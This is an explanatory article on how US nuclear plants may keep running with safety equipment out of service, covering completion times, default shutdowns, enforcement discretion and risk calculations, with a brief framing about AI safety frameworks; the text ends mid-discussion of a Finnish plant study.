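# Running a reactor with safety equipment out of service: time limits, NRC enforcement discretion and lessons for AI safety frameworks

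## How a nuclear reactor comes to run with safety equipment out of service

Commercial nuclear reactors in the United States operate under licences that specify which safety equipment must work while the reactor runs. When a pump, valve or generator breaks or fails a test, the company that holds the licence (the licensee) usually has a fixed time to repair it, commonly hours or days, and may keep the reactor running in the meantime. If the licensee does not finish in time, it must normally shut the reactor down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that issues and enforces the licences, can agree in advance not to enforce the limit at one plant for a short stated period. It calls this decision a Notice of Enforcement Discretion (NOED).

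### Decay heat and standby equipment

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium and plutonium atoms in a chain reaction. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, but the fragments of atoms that have already split are radioactive, and their decay keeps heating the fuel. This decay heat is roughly 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full thermal power just after shutdown, about 1.5 per cent an hour later and around half a per cent after a day. In a large reactor, with a thermal output of some 3,000 megawatts, half a per cent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away about 20 tonnes of water an hour. Without cooling, the water around the fuel boils off, and the fuel overheats and eventually melts. A shut-down reactor therefore still needs water, pumps and electricity to run the pumps.

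Most US plants are pressurised-water reactors. Hot water from the core flows through steam generators, which are large heat exchangers, and boils a separate supply of water. While the plant runs, the main feedwater pumps replace the water that has boiled away. Those pumps may stop after a sudden shutdown, and a smaller system called emergency feedwater (auxiliary feedwater at many plants) then keeps the steam generators supplied. If the plant loses its connection to the grid, emergency diesel generators start automatically and power the safety equipment.

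Both systems sit idle almost all the time. A broken standby pump does not affect electricity output, so the reactor can physically run without it, and the fault can go unnoticed until the next test.

Designers guard against such faults by installing redundant trains, two or more sets of equipment that can each perform the same safety function. In a hypothetical plant with two diesel generators, each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. While one generator is out of service for maintenance, the chance of having no emergency power when the plant needs it rises a hundredfold, to one in 100. Real trains fail together somewhat more often than they would if their failures were independent, because two machines of the same design, maintained by the same crew, can share a fault.

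The added risk also depends on how long the repair takes. Suppose the plant loses grid power once in ten years on average. The chance that this happens during a three-day repair, and that the remaining generator then fails, is about eight in a million. A six-day repair doubles that chance, so limiting the repair time limits the added risk.

### Why shutting down carries a risk of its own

A reactor shuts down through a sequence of states, which the technical specifications (the part of the licence that sets operating limits) number as modes. The numbering below is the usual one for pressurised-water reactors, and the temperatures are from Westinghouse designs.

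| Mode | Name | State of the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power operation | Chain reaction running, above 5 per cent of full power |
| 2 | Startup | Chain reaction running or about to start, at 5 per cent or less |
| 3 | Hot standby | Chain reaction stopped, cooling water at 350°F (177°C) or more |
| 4 | Hot shutdown | Cooling water between 200°F and 350°F |
| 5 | Cold shutdown | Cooling water at 200°F (93°C) or less |
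| 6 | Refuelling | Reactor vessel open, or its lid not fully bolted down |

Boiling-water reactors, the other US type, have no hot standby, so their cold shutdown is Mode 4.

To get from Mode 1 to Mode 5, operators lower the power, stop the chain reaction and use the steam generators to remove the decay heat. Once the water is cool enough, they switch to a different set of pumps and heat exchangers, the residual heat removal system. At each step they must realign valves and rely on equipment that was idle an hour before. If the broken component is an emergency feedwater pump, the shutdown relies on the system that is short of a pump. The shutdown also takes a large power station off the grid, and the plant may need power from the grid to run its cooling.

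According to the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), an appendix to its enforcement manual, the agency has historically regarded full power and cold shutdown as the two safest states for a plant, and holds that moving between them can raise the risk. The appendix gives no figures for this, and the balance in a particular case must depend on what has broken. The same reasoning has shaped proposals about where a shutdown should end. The NRC's *Risk Management Technical Specifications*, a web page from 2012, describes an initiative to let licensees repair some systems while the plant is in hot shutdown, without cooling it all the way down.

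### The routes open when equipment fails

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, technical specifications "shall be a part of any license issued" to operate a reactor (quoted in NRC, *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, 2011). A licensee that breaks a specification therefore breaks its licence, and it cannot change a specification without the NRC's approval.

Section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36), published online in the eCFR as *Technical specifications*, governs the content of a plant's technical specifications. It distinguishes safety limits from limiting conditions for operation (LCOs). Safety limits are bounds on quantities such as temperature and pressure that protect the physical barriers around the radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds one, the licensee must shut it down and may not restart it without the Commission's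 authorisation. An LCO sets the minimum equipment or performance that must be available for the plant to run. When a plant does not meet an LCO, the licensee must either shut down the reactor or follow whatever remedial action the specifications permit. The second option is the basis for running a reactor with equipment out of service.

Suppose, then, that one of two diesel generators fails a test. It may still run, but if it cannot perform its specified safety function it is inoperable. The licensee has up to five routes:

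1. It can repair the generator within the completion time, the period that the specifications allow for the required action. The clock generally starts when the licensee discovers the problem, and the repair needs no permission from the NRC.
2. It can calculate a longer completion time from the plant's actual condition, if its licence includes an approved programme for doing so. The result is a risk-informed completion time (RICT), and a fixed maximum caps it.
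3. It can apply for an emergency amendment, a fast change to the licence itself. The NRC can dispense with prior public notice if delay would force a shutdown or a cut in power and if it finds that the change involves no significant hazards consideration.
4. It can ask for a NOED. The licence stays as it was, and the NRC agrees not to enforce one of its limits for a stated time.
5. It can shut the reactor down. This route is open from the first minute, and it is the only one left when the others have failed or run out.

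The NRC prefers a license amendment to a NOED. Its staff may consider a NOED only if a licensing action such as an emergency amendment cannot resolve a situation that the licensee could not reasonably have avoided. The NRC also tells its staff to look at what the licensee did about equipment that was visibly getting worse, because it is not acceptable to "just plan on requesting a NOED once something breaks". Licensees are not entitled to a NOED, and the staff may decline a request.

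10 CFR 50.54(x) differs from these five because the licensee can use it without asking anyone outside the plant. Under the text in the eCFR, a licensee may take reasonable action that departs from its licence in an emergency if the action is immediately necessary to protect public health and safety and no adequate or equivalent action within the licence is immediately apparent. At an operating plant, a senior operator personally licensed by the NRC must approve the action first. The regulations require a senior operator in the control room whenever the unit is in any mode other than cold shutdown or refuelling, so one is always at hand to give approval.

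The provision dates from the early 1980s. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982) records that the commissioners voted 5–0 on 15 July 1982 to publish the proposal, and the NRC presented the change in its draft notice as a clarification of existing rules. The provision lets an operator set aside a specification only during an accident, when following it would interfere with protecting the public. NOEDs exist for cases such as a licensee wanting two more days to repair a diesel generator, where nobody is in immediate danger and obeying the licence would probably cause a shutdown with no safety benefit.

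### From the 1968 rule to the four criteria

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued 10 CFR 50.36, the rule on technical specifications, in December 1968. Each early plant had its own specifications, and regulators later drew up standard sets for each manufacturer's reactor designs. When it revised the rule, the NRC explained in the Federal Register (1995) that the specifications had grown since 1969 to include nearly every requirement on reactor operation, partly because there were no clear criteria for what belonged in them. Applications to amend them increased several-fold. The agency concluded that this growth had drawn attention away from the most important requirements, with an "adverse but unquantifiable impact on safety".

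An NRC task group acknowledged in 1983 that earlier regulators had set allowable outage times (the older name for completion times) by engineering judgement. The group wanted judgement to remain the primary basis, but thought that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident, could be a significant aid.

Reforming the specifications took more than a decade. In 1982 the NRC proposed to split them into two classes and let licensees change most of the second class without prior approval. It then deferred the plan, partly because it could not define the line between the classes. Two studies in 1985, one by NRC staff and one by an industry group, recommended criteria for what to keep and a complete rewrite of the standard specifications. The NRC published three criteria in an interim policy statement in 1987. At a briefing in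 December 1990, NRC staff described a draft package of about 15,000 pages with some 4,000 changes (NRC, 1990). The improved standard specifications came out in September 1992, in five volumes for five families of reactor. The final policy statement of July 1993 added a fourth criterion, and a rule in July 1995 put all four into NRC regulations.

Under that rule an item must have an LCO if it meets any one of these:

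1. It is installed instrumentation that detects, and shows in the control room, a significant deterioration of the boundary that holds in the reactor's cooling water.
2. It is a process variable, design feature or operating restriction that the analysis of a design basis accident (one that the plant must be able to withstand) takes as its starting point.
3. It is part of the primary means of mitigating such an accident. Emergency feedwater and diesel generators belong here.
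4. Operating experience or PRA has shown it to be significant to public health and safety.

Requirements that met none of the four could move to documents that the licensee controls.

The industry objected to the fourth criterion. One commenter argued that it went beyond the "adequate protection" standard on which the other three were based, and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards had already asked for a clearer definition of "significant". The Commission replied that it would provide guidance as it gained experience with PRA, and it named four systems that already qualified, including residual heat removal.

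A different commenter opposed the whole reform, arguing that shorter specifications would weaken enforcement, reduce attention to safety and leave the public fewer licence amendments to contest. The commenter also objected to the word "unquantifiable", writing, "Perhaps if it is unquantifiable, the alleged adverse impact does not really exist." In the Federal Register notice, the Commission acknowledged the limits of its numbers but went ahead. It expected a clearer focus for operators and fewer plant upsets caused by the specifications' own required actions, an expectation based on reasoning rather than measurements. Its reply on public participation was incomplete. Members of the public could take part in the amendment that moved a requirement out of the licence, but later changes to that requirement might not need an amendment.

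Conversion was voluntary for plants with licences from before 18 August 1995, so the wording of LCOs still varies between older plants. The NRC's *Technical Specifications* page lists current standard sets for the five operating reactor types and the newer Westinghouse AP1000, and the agency encourages licensees to adopt them. The NRC is now broadly revising reactor licensing through a proposed rule of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, whose summary of major provisions does not list 10 CFR 50.36 or 50.54(x). NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

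Developers of advanced AI systems now publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the safeguards their models require at each level of capability or risk. The people who design these frameworks have reason to study reactor licensing, because they too must decide what happens when a required safeguard fails while the system is in use.

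## What the technical specifications say: conditions, required actions and time limits

Under 10 CFR 50.36(c)(2), a reactor that no longer meets a limiting condition for operation (LCO) may keep running only if the licensee follows "any remedial action permitted by the technical specifications" until the reactor meets the condition again. The provision sets no limit in hours. Every time limit is in the individual plant's specifications.

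The NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, the *Westinghouse STS*, are a template for each plant's technical specifications. The fifth revision dates from September 2021, according to the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021). Square brackets mark figures that vary from plant to plant. Only the version in a plant's licence binds its licensee.

### One specification taken apart

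LCO 3.8.1 covers alternating-current (AC) power for the safety equipment while the reactor is in Modes 1 to 4. It requires two separate circuits from the grid and two diesel generators, one for each train. In cold shutdown and refuelling, a different LCO requires only one circuit and one generator.

A table below the LCO lists conditions, which are the ways a plant can fail to meet the LCO, such as having one generator inoperable or having both inoperable. Each condition has required actions, and each action has a completion time. The specification ends with surveillance requirements, which are periodic tests that the equipment must pass.

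The tests set numerical limits for whether a generator is "operable". In the template, the licensee starts each generator every 31 days and checks that it settles between 3,740 and 4,580 volts and between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz. Every 184 days it also checks that the generator reaches the minimum voltage and frequency within 10 seconds. A generator that takes 12 seconds fails the test and is inoperable, even though it runs and could carry its load. The definition also covers whatever the generator depends on, such as its controls, cooling water and lubrication.

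Suppose one generator fails its monthly start. Within an hour, and every eight hours after that, the licensee must check that the circuits from the grid are live and correctly connected. Within 24 hours, it must either establish that the other generator does not share the fault or test-start that generator. It must restore the failed generator within 72 hours.

Another required action covers a broken generator in one train combined with broken equipment in the other. If generator A and the cooling pump in train B are both broken, pump A can still run on grid power, but the plant would have neither pump if the grid failed. If this combination still exists four hours after the licensee discovers it, the licensee must declare pump A inoperable too and follow the stricter rules for two inoperable pumps.

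When any of these deadlines passes, the reactor must be in hot standby within 6 hours and hot shutdown within 12. Both periods start at the same moment, so a crew that reaches hot standby in 2 hours has 10 left to reach hot shutdown. If mechanics finish the repair before the reactor reaches hot shutdown, the operators may stop the shutdown. Otherwise, the plant may stay in hot shutdown while the repair continues. Many other specifications also require cold shutdown, typically within 36 hours.

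The time to restore power sources shrinks as more of them fail:

| Out of service | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| One grid circuit | 72 hours |
| One diesel generator | 72 hours |
| Both grid circuits | 24 hours to restore one |
| One grid circuit and one generator | 12 hours to restore either |
| Both diesel generators | 2 hours to restore one |
| Three or more of the four sources | None; the default shutdown applies at once |

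A plant with an approved programme may substitute a risk-informed completion time in the first four rows, but the template does not include this option when both generators are out.

Two hours with both generators out is still riskier than 72 hours with one out. In the hypothetical two-generator plant used earlier, the chance of losing all AC power is about eight in a million during the 72 hours and about 23 in a million during the two hours.

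### When the clock starts

The completion time starts when a senior licensed operator on the shift determines that the plant does not meet the LCO. The equipment may have broken at any time since its last test, and a licensee may extend the interval between tests by 25% under the specifications, so tests due every 31 days may be nearly 39 days apart. A generator that broke the day after a successful start could be out of order for more than five weeks before its 72-hour completion time started. If firm evidence later shows that the fault lasted longer than the completion time, the licensee must report to the NRC that the plant ran in a condition its specifications prohibit.

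A licensee that has overlooked a test gets more time than the quarter-interval margin allows. After discovering the missed test, it may put off declaring the LCO unmet for up to 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is longer. That allows up to 31 more days for the monthly start and up to 18 more months for the generator's 24-hour endurance run, which the template schedules every 18 months. The licensee must have a reasonable expectation that the equipment will pass, and it must evaluate and manage the risk of any delay beyond 24 hours. If the equipment fails the test or the delay runs out, the licensee must immediately declare the LCO unmet and start the required actions. The delay does not apply to equipment that the crew already knows is faulty.

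The delay is allowed because a late test is weak evidence that the equipment is broken, and most tests end in a pass. The drawback is that the longest delays apply to the faults that go longest without a check.

Licensees also have increasing control over test intervals. The Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group's *Licensing Committee 2022+ Product Catalog* (2025) describes a surveillance frequency control programme, under which a plant can lengthen its test intervals through a risk-informed process. Some tests themselves reduce safety. In May 2025 the NRC approved a change that removes the test in which all the diesel generators start simultaneously. That test, typically done every ten years, made every generator inoperable while it lasted.

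### A second failure and the default shutdown

If a second item fails under a condition that already applies, the time limit does not normally restart. In one of the NRC's worked examples, a licensee has seven days to restore a single broken pump. If one pump fails on day 0 and a second on day 6, the plant must start to shut down, because the specification has no condition for two broken pumps. If the crew repairs the first pump within a few hours, the shutdown can stop. The deadline for the second pump is then the earlier of day 13 (seven days after its own failure was discovered) and day 8 (the original seven days plus 24 hours), so the crew has until day 8, two days after the second pump failed.

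One fault can also leave several LCOs unmet. When a cooling-water system breaks down, every pump it cools becomes inoperable by definition. LCO 3.0.6 generally lets the licensee follow only the required actions for the cooling system. But the licensee must also check whether the plant has lost a safety function altogether and, if so, take the actions required for that loss.

LCO 3.0.3 is the default for everything that the individual tables leave uncovered. It applies when the licensee has not carried out the required actions, when no action fits the situation, or when a table sends the licensee there directly. The licensee must begin to act within one hour, and the reactor must be in:

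- hot standby within 7 hours
- hot shutdown within 13 hours
- cold shutdown within 37 hours.

All the time limits are counted from the start. The licensee may stop the shutdown if it restores enough equipment to operate under the limiting condition for operation (LCO) or its required actions.

According to *Draft Traveler for NRC Feedback* (Mann, 2021), pressurised-water reactors originally had to reach hot standby within one hour. In 1980, an NRC generic letter changed this to one hour to prepare and six more to reach hot standby, partly so that plants could coordinate with grid operators.

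Mann was writing for the Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF), an industry group that drafts changes, called travelers, to the standard specifications. Once the NRC approves a traveler, a licensee can apply to adopt it without repeating the full justification.

The 2021 draft proposed a delay of 24 hours before an unplanned shutdown under LCO 3.0.3, provided that the licensee assessed and managed the risk. The case for the delay rests on how rare these shutdowns are. In ten years of event reports, covering about 1,000 reactor-years, Mann counted 52 immediate shutdowns required by the specifications, or one per 19 reactor-years. Operators completed only about half of the shutdowns they began under LCO 3.0.3, which suggests that with a little more time they often would not have needed to start one. In the industry's experience, people also make more errors under time pressure, and one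 hour is too short to seek a licence amendment or a NOED.

These figures show that such shutdowns are rare and often unnecessary in hindsight. A separate risk calculation for the equipment concerned is needed to determine whether a hurried shutdown is more dangerous than a day at full power with, for example, both trains of containment spray out of service.

*Summary of November 13, 2024, Public Meeting with the TSTF* (Honcharik, 2024) records that NRC staff pressed the industry on this point. By then the industry group was proposing a delay of six hours instead of one, and up to 24 hours if the risk was acceptable. It planned to raise the acceptable added probability of core damage from one in a million to one in 100,000 if the licensee took steps to manage the risk and weighed factors that it could not quantify. The staff asked the group to justify the six hours and to consider a limit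 on the risk at any one moment, so that the worst failures would still lead to a shutdown. They also wanted licensees to document their reasons for continuing to operate.

The meeting also showed a problem with numerical limits. LCO 3.0.3 applies when every instrument that detects reactor coolant leaks is out of service, although both sides considered this condition clearly low in risk. Risk models do not include these instruments, so requiring a calculated figure would prevent extra time from being granted in one of the cases where it was easiest to justify. The industry group agreed to look for criteria that would cover these instruments.

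The NRC has since approved a fifth revision of the traveler, which the Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group lists as "Revise LCO 3.0.3 to Require Managing Risk". The Callaway plant in Missouri has applied to adopt it, and the NRC released the application in May 2026 (NRC's *Callaway Plant Unit 1, Application to Revise Technical Specifications to Adopt TSTF-585* (2026)). A plant that does not adopt the change keeps its existing rule.

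Other travelers have narrowed the default shutdown in smaller ways. The NRC's *Model Safety Evaluation for Plant-Specific Adoption of Technical Specifications Task Force Traveler* describes one that gives some conditions at Combustion Engineering plants specific required actions, so that those conditions no longer lead to LCO 3.0.3. Boiling-water reactors have had an extra step, which is to reach Mode 2 within about seven hours. The NRC agreed to remove this step in December 2024, in its *Final Safety Evaluation of Technical Specifications Task Force Traveler TSTF-597, Revision 0*.

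### How alternating failures can outlast every clock

The limits on a second failure apply only within a single condition. This leaves a gap, because many LCOs cover two kinds of equipment, each with its own condition and time limit. In the NRC's example, one train of function X may be out of service for seven days and one train of function Y for 72 hours. If one of each is out, the licensee must restore one of them within 72 hours.

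Imagine the following run of faults:

| Day | Event | Deadline that then applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | X fails | X by day 7 |
| 6 | Y fails | X by day 7, Y by day 9 |
| 6, later | Crew restores X | Y by day 9 |
| 8 | X fails again | Y by day 9, X by day 15 |
| 8, later | Crew restores Y | X by day 15 |
| 14 | Y fails again | X by day 15, Y by day 17 |

The crew meets every deadline, but the plant has not met the LCO at any time since day 0. This pattern could continue indefinitely. Under LCO 3.8.1, a grid circuit and a diesel generator could alternate in the same way.

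Earlier editions of the standard specifications closed the gap with a second completion time, which ran from when the plant first failed to meet the LCO and did not restart when the broken item changed. It was ten days for X and Y, the sum of the two separate limits, and six days for AC power. The NRC approved removing these second limits on 1 December 2005, through traveler TSTF-439 (NRC's *Changes related to Section 3.8.5, Distribution Systems* (2014)).

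The current text says that operation could continue indefinitely in this way, which it calls "inconsistent with the basis of the Completion Times". Licensees must have administrative controls that limit the total time for any unbroken run of conditions, but the standard text sets no maximum. Inspectors could once check the operators' log against a figure in the licence, but now they have to judge whether the licensee's own procedures extended the time inappropriately. The change allows for coincidences that pose little risk, but it replaces a fixed limit with one that the licensee sets.

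### Starting up and planned maintenance

So far the equipment has failed while the reactor was running. A licensee may also want to start a reactor, or move it to a higher mode, with something already broken. LCO 3.0.4 permits this in three circumstances:

- The required actions would let the plant stay in the new mode for an unlimited time.
- The licensee has assessed the risk, found the change of mode acceptable and put any appropriate precautions in place.
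- The individual specification contains a specific allowance.

These restrictions never prevent operators from changing mode to shut the plant down or to comply with a required action.

LCO 3.8.1 does not allow the first two routes for a broken diesel generator. Because a plant may stay in hot shutdown indefinitely while it repairs a generator, the first route would otherwise let a reactor heat up from cold shutdown with the generator still broken. A note in the table forbids this. Another note excludes diesel generators from the route based on risk assessment. A plant in cold shutdown must therefore repair the generator before it heats up, even though a plant at full power could operate for 72 hours with the same fault. The difference makes sense if completion times are meant partly to avoid unnecessary shutdowns, since a plant in cold shutdown has already shut down.

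Completion times also apply when nothing has failed. A licensee may take a working generator out of service for an overhaul, declare it inoperable and use the 72 hours to do the work. The bases, the explanations that accompany the specifications, accept testing, preventive maintenance and investigation of problems as reasons for doing this, but not operational convenience. Under 10 CFR 50.36 the bases are not part of the specifications, and a licensee can change them under a control programme without prior NRC approval, as Mann points out. The exclusion of operational convenience therefore has less legal force than the 72-hour limit.

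A separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.65(a)(4), has required licensees since November 2000 to assess and manage the increase in risk before they carry out maintenance, including tests and repairs. This covers combined risks that separate completion times can miss. A plant could overhaul a diesel generator in one train while an emergency feedwater pump is out in the other, with both jobs inside their limits, and the combination could add far more risk than either job alone. The assessment must consider the condition the plant will be in during the work. A licensee might then postpone one of the jobs, keep people away from the equipment that still works, or choose a week when storms are unlikely.

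Section 11 of NUMARC 93-01, the industry's guide to these assessments, matches the response to the added risk. According to Honcharik's summary, normal work controls are enough when the added core damage probability is below one in a million. The regulation sets no numerical limit or maximum duration, so it supplements the completion times without replacing them.

The specifications now also include two allowances that let a licensee delay declaring a system's LCO unmet, both on the condition that it assesses and manages the risk. LCO 3.0.8 covers snubbers, the shock absorbers that protect pipes during an earthquake or a sudden surge. A licensee that removes one can wait up to 72 hours if the work affects only one train, and up to 12 hours if it affects more. LCO 3.0.9 allows up to 30 days for barriers, such as a door that keeps floodwater out of a pump room, as long as at least one train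 of the protected system remains operable with its own barriers in place. If that train then fails, the licensee has 24 hours to restore it before the allowance ends. Under both provisions, the ordinary completion time begins only when the allowance ends.

Taking working equipment out of service for planned maintenance has a practical drawback. A crew that plans 60 hours of work within a 72-hour limit has 12 hours left to deal with any problems it finds. If it discovers a cracked part and has no spare on site, the plant may have to shut down or ask the NRC for more time, even though the equipment worked when the job began.

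Nearly all of these changes came through travelers and licence amendments, while the sentence in 10 CFR 50.36(c)(2) stayed the same. The NRC's proposed reactor rule of July 2026 lists only one change concerning technical specifications, which is to drop some material on them from licence renewal applications.

The specifications do not show how licensees use the time they are allowed. A repair that takes 70 of its 72 hours complies as fully as one that takes five, and licensees do not normally have to report either to the NRC. Every completion time begins when a shift supervisor declares equipment inoperable, but the specifications also do not show how readily supervisors do this when they doubt that a pump works.

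## How the risk of an outage is calculated and compared with shutting down

The time limits in the technical specifications are older than the calculations that engineers now use to justify them. *Risk-based analysis of allowed outage times in nuclear power plants*, a 1985 Brookhaven National Laboratory paper, describes the limits then in force as "primarily based on engineering judgments". Engineers had judged how important a component was to safety and roughly how long a repair would take. *Probabilistic analysis of allowed outage times relaxation at a PWR plant*, a 1986 Brookhaven paper, adds that the limits "were not directly risk-based" and that their benefit to the public is difficult to establish. An NRC task group had acknowledged much the same in 1983.

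The 1986 paper reviewed a Westinghouse proposal to extend the outage time limits for several safety systems at the Byron plant from three days to seven. To judge such a proposal, a reviewer needs to know how much risk each day of the outage adds and how much risk shutting down would carry.

Even with these risk calculations, the NRC advises licensees to choose new completion times from the customary round figures (8, 12, 24 or 72 hours, 7 days, 14 days and so on), because standard intervals are easier to schedule and audit.

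### From a broken generator to a probability of core damage

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) starts with events that disturb the plant, such as a loss of grid power, and traces which further failures would lead to core damage. A minimal cut set is a combination of these events and failures that is just enough to damage the core, so that removing any one of them would prevent the damage. The frequencies of all the minimal cut sets add up to roughly the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year.

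The hypothetical plant with two diesel generators loses the grid once in ten years, and each generator fails once in 100 attempts. If the crew also fails to restore power in time to save the fuel once in 50 attempts, the cut set in which all four failures occur has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year. Suppose the other cut sets bring the plant's total CDF to 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year, which is one accident in 100,000 years of operation.

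When the crew takes generator A out of service, the analyst sets its chance of failure to 1 and recalculates. The cut set rises a hundredfold to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and the total CDF to about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The incremental conditional core damage probability (ICCDP) converts this into the risk of one outage:

ICCDP = (CDF with the equipment out − baseline CDF) × duration in years

For a 48-hour outage, the added probability of core damage is (3 × 10⁻⁵ − 1 × 10⁻⁵) × 48/8,760, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ (one in nine million). All the inputs are illustrative.

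The NRC defines the duration as the whole completion time, even if most repairs finish sooner, so a 72-hour limit gives an ICCDP of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Both CDF figures assume that other equipment is out of service for its average share of the year, so the result does not describe the risk on a day when, for example, an emergency feedwater pump is also out of service.

The reason for the outage also matters. If the crew has taken generator A apart for planned maintenance, it has learned nothing bad about generator B. If A has broken down, B may have the same fault. Analysts represent this with a factor called beta, the share of failures that affect both machines. With a beta of 5 per cent, B's chance of failing rises from 1 in 100 to about 6 in 100 once A has failed. The NRC instructs licensees to treat the two cases differently in their calculations, and the difference is large:

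| State of the hypothetical plant | Added CDF per year | Time allowed | ICCDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generator out for planned work | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 72 hours | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One generator broken, fault possibly shared | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 72 hours | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Both generators out | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 hours | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

This is why a crew must either rule out a shared fault or test-start the other generator within 24 hours. A successful start removes much of the extra risk shown in the second row.

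The traditional limits are fairly consistent in this invented plant, since the three risks lie within a factor of about six. Mankamo (1993) notes in *Risk based optimization of technical specifications for operation of nuclear power plants*, a report for the International Atomic Energy Agency, that the risk effects of requirements in real specifications can differ by orders of magnitude. Making those limits consistent would therefore mean relaxing many of them and tightening some.

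Core damage does not harm the public if the containment building holds. A parallel measure, the incremental conditional large early release probability (ICLERP), covers accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can take protective action. It uses the same formula, with the large early release frequency (LERF) in place of CDF. Suppose the hypothetical plant has a LERF of 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year, and a containment valve sticks open so that every core-damage accident becomes a large early release. The CDF does not change, so the ICCDP is zero and does not reflect the added risk of a release. The LERF rises to 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and 48 hours in that state gives an ICLERP of about 5 × 10⁻⁸.

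### When the outage recurs

The technical specifications do not usually restrict how often a plant may use a completion time. To calculate the risk added per year, an analyst multiplies the added CDF by the average length of an outage and the number of outages per year. If generator A is out for planned work four times a year, for 48 hours each time, the yearly addition is 4.4 × 10⁻⁷, about 4 per cent of the baseline. Analysts do not normally add the ICCDPs for separate outages, but they do add the yearly contributions from different components. These contributions can also reinforce one another when the components belong to the same cut set.

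According to the NRC, a component may be down for planned maintenance 3 to 10 times as often as it fails. Samanta, Kim and colleagues point out in *Handbook of Methods for Risk-Based Analysis of Technical Specifications* that completion times were originally meant for repairs. Some plants maintain their systems in rotation and spend a significant part of the year with one LCO or another unmet. Their actual CDF can then be higher than the figure in the PRA. The paper summarises NUREG/CR-6141, a handbook that Brookhaven completed in 1994 with NRC sponsorship.

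The yearly risk added by a longer limit depends on whether crews use the extra time. There are no repair data for a limit that is only proposed, so the NRC lets a licensee assume that the average repair lengthens in proportion to the limit. Mankamo criticises studies that assume every repair takes all the time allowed. At the Finnish plant he studied, the limit for one train of the heat removal system was 30 days, but the average repair took less than a day. A longer limit for breakdowns may therefore add little risk over a year. A longer limit for planned maintenance may add more, because managers schedule the work to fit the limit.

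### What counts as a small increase

Regulatory Guide 1.177 sets out how NRC staff judge a request to change a completion time on the basis of risk. Licensees may use other methods. The NRC issued the guide in August 1998 and revised it in May 2011 and January 2021, according to its list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*.

The 1998 edition treated an ICCDP below 5 × 10⁻⁷ and an ICLERP below 5 × 10⁻⁸ as small. In 2011 the NRC doubled these figures to 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁷. It also added separate guidelines for one-time extensions, which allow the risk to be ten times higher if the licensee takes effective compensatory measures. When the NRC announced the current revision, it listed an updated treatment of defence in depth, new terms for the adequacy of a PRA and a clearer distinction between temporary and permanent extensions, but no change to the numerical guidelines. NOEDs and RICTs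 have their own numerical limits.

The NRC chose the 2011 figures for consistency with the industry's maintenance guide, NUMARC 93-01. They are conventions about what counts as a small risk and were not derived from how much harm the public would accept.

Applied alone, these risk thresholds would allow long outages. In the hypothetical plant, planned work on one generator would take 18 days to reach an ICCDP of 1 × 10⁻⁶, and a one-time extension with compensatory measures could last half a year. A generator that had broken down for an unknown reason would reach 1 × 10⁻⁶ in about 73 hours. This is almost exactly the traditional limit, but the match depends entirely on the invented beta of 5 per cent.

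The NRC therefore applies other tests besides these figures. A permanent change must satisfy Regulatory Guide 1.174, which limits the increase in average yearly risk and treats a rise in CDF below 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year as very small. The licensee must look for dangerous combinations of outages and restrict them. Since no one can list every combination in advance, the licensee must also assess each configuration when it arises, which 10 CFR 50.65(a)(4) already requires for maintenance. After the change, it must monitor whether the equipment still performs as the analysis assumed.

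Two further tests come from traditional engineering. One is defence in depth, which means keeping several independent ways of preventing an accident and limiting its consequences. It protects against failures that nobody has foreseen and that a PRA therefore cannot include. A longer completion time should preserve redundancy, introduce no new way for trains to fail together and avoid relying too heavily on procedures. The licensee should also consider whether it would be voluntarily taking equipment out of service when severe weather is forecast.

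To pass the safety margin test, the plant must still be able to meet the acceptance criteria in its safety analysis with the equipment out of service and nothing else broken. Designers normally have to assume one failure in addition to the accident. During a completion time the plant runs without that extra protection, and the time limit is the main control on how long this lasts.

A licensee's request should not rest on PRA results alone. The NRC describes its figures as approximate, and staff can reject a request that meets them. The guide also allows qualitative arguments where a calculation would add little.

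### Repairing at power or shutting down

The ICCDP compares the risk during an equipment outage with the risk when the plant is in its normal condition. But a crew with a broken pump must choose between repairing it at power and shutting down, and the formula leaves out the risk of shutting down.

Most applications also leave out the risk of shutting down. According to the NRC, licensees have usually either ignored it or assumed that it would strengthen their case. The guide suggests calculating it when the risk at power is close to the guidelines or somewhat above them. Analysts are therefore most likely to study shutdown risk when a licensee needs it to justify more time, so the published comparisons may not represent all systems.

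Repairing a system that removes decay heat may be safer with the reactor at power than after shutting it down. For such systems, Samanta and colleagues reject the conventional rules' assumption that a shut-down plant is relatively safe.

Mankamo tested this at the TVO plant at Olkiluoto in Finland, which has two 710-megawatt boiling-water reactors. Four trains supply cooling water for residual heat removal. Under the design assumptions, each train has half the capacity needed, though one train is enough in most situations. The rules allowed the reactor to run for 30 days with one train out of service and three days with two out. With three or four out, the reactor had to be in cold shutdown within 24 hours.

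The rules were also inconsistent. The pumps that circulate reactor water through the normal shutdown cooling path belong to a separate system. If that system failed, the plant could not use its normal path, yet the specifications required only prompt restoration, not a shutdown. This discrepancy was one of the main reasons for the study.

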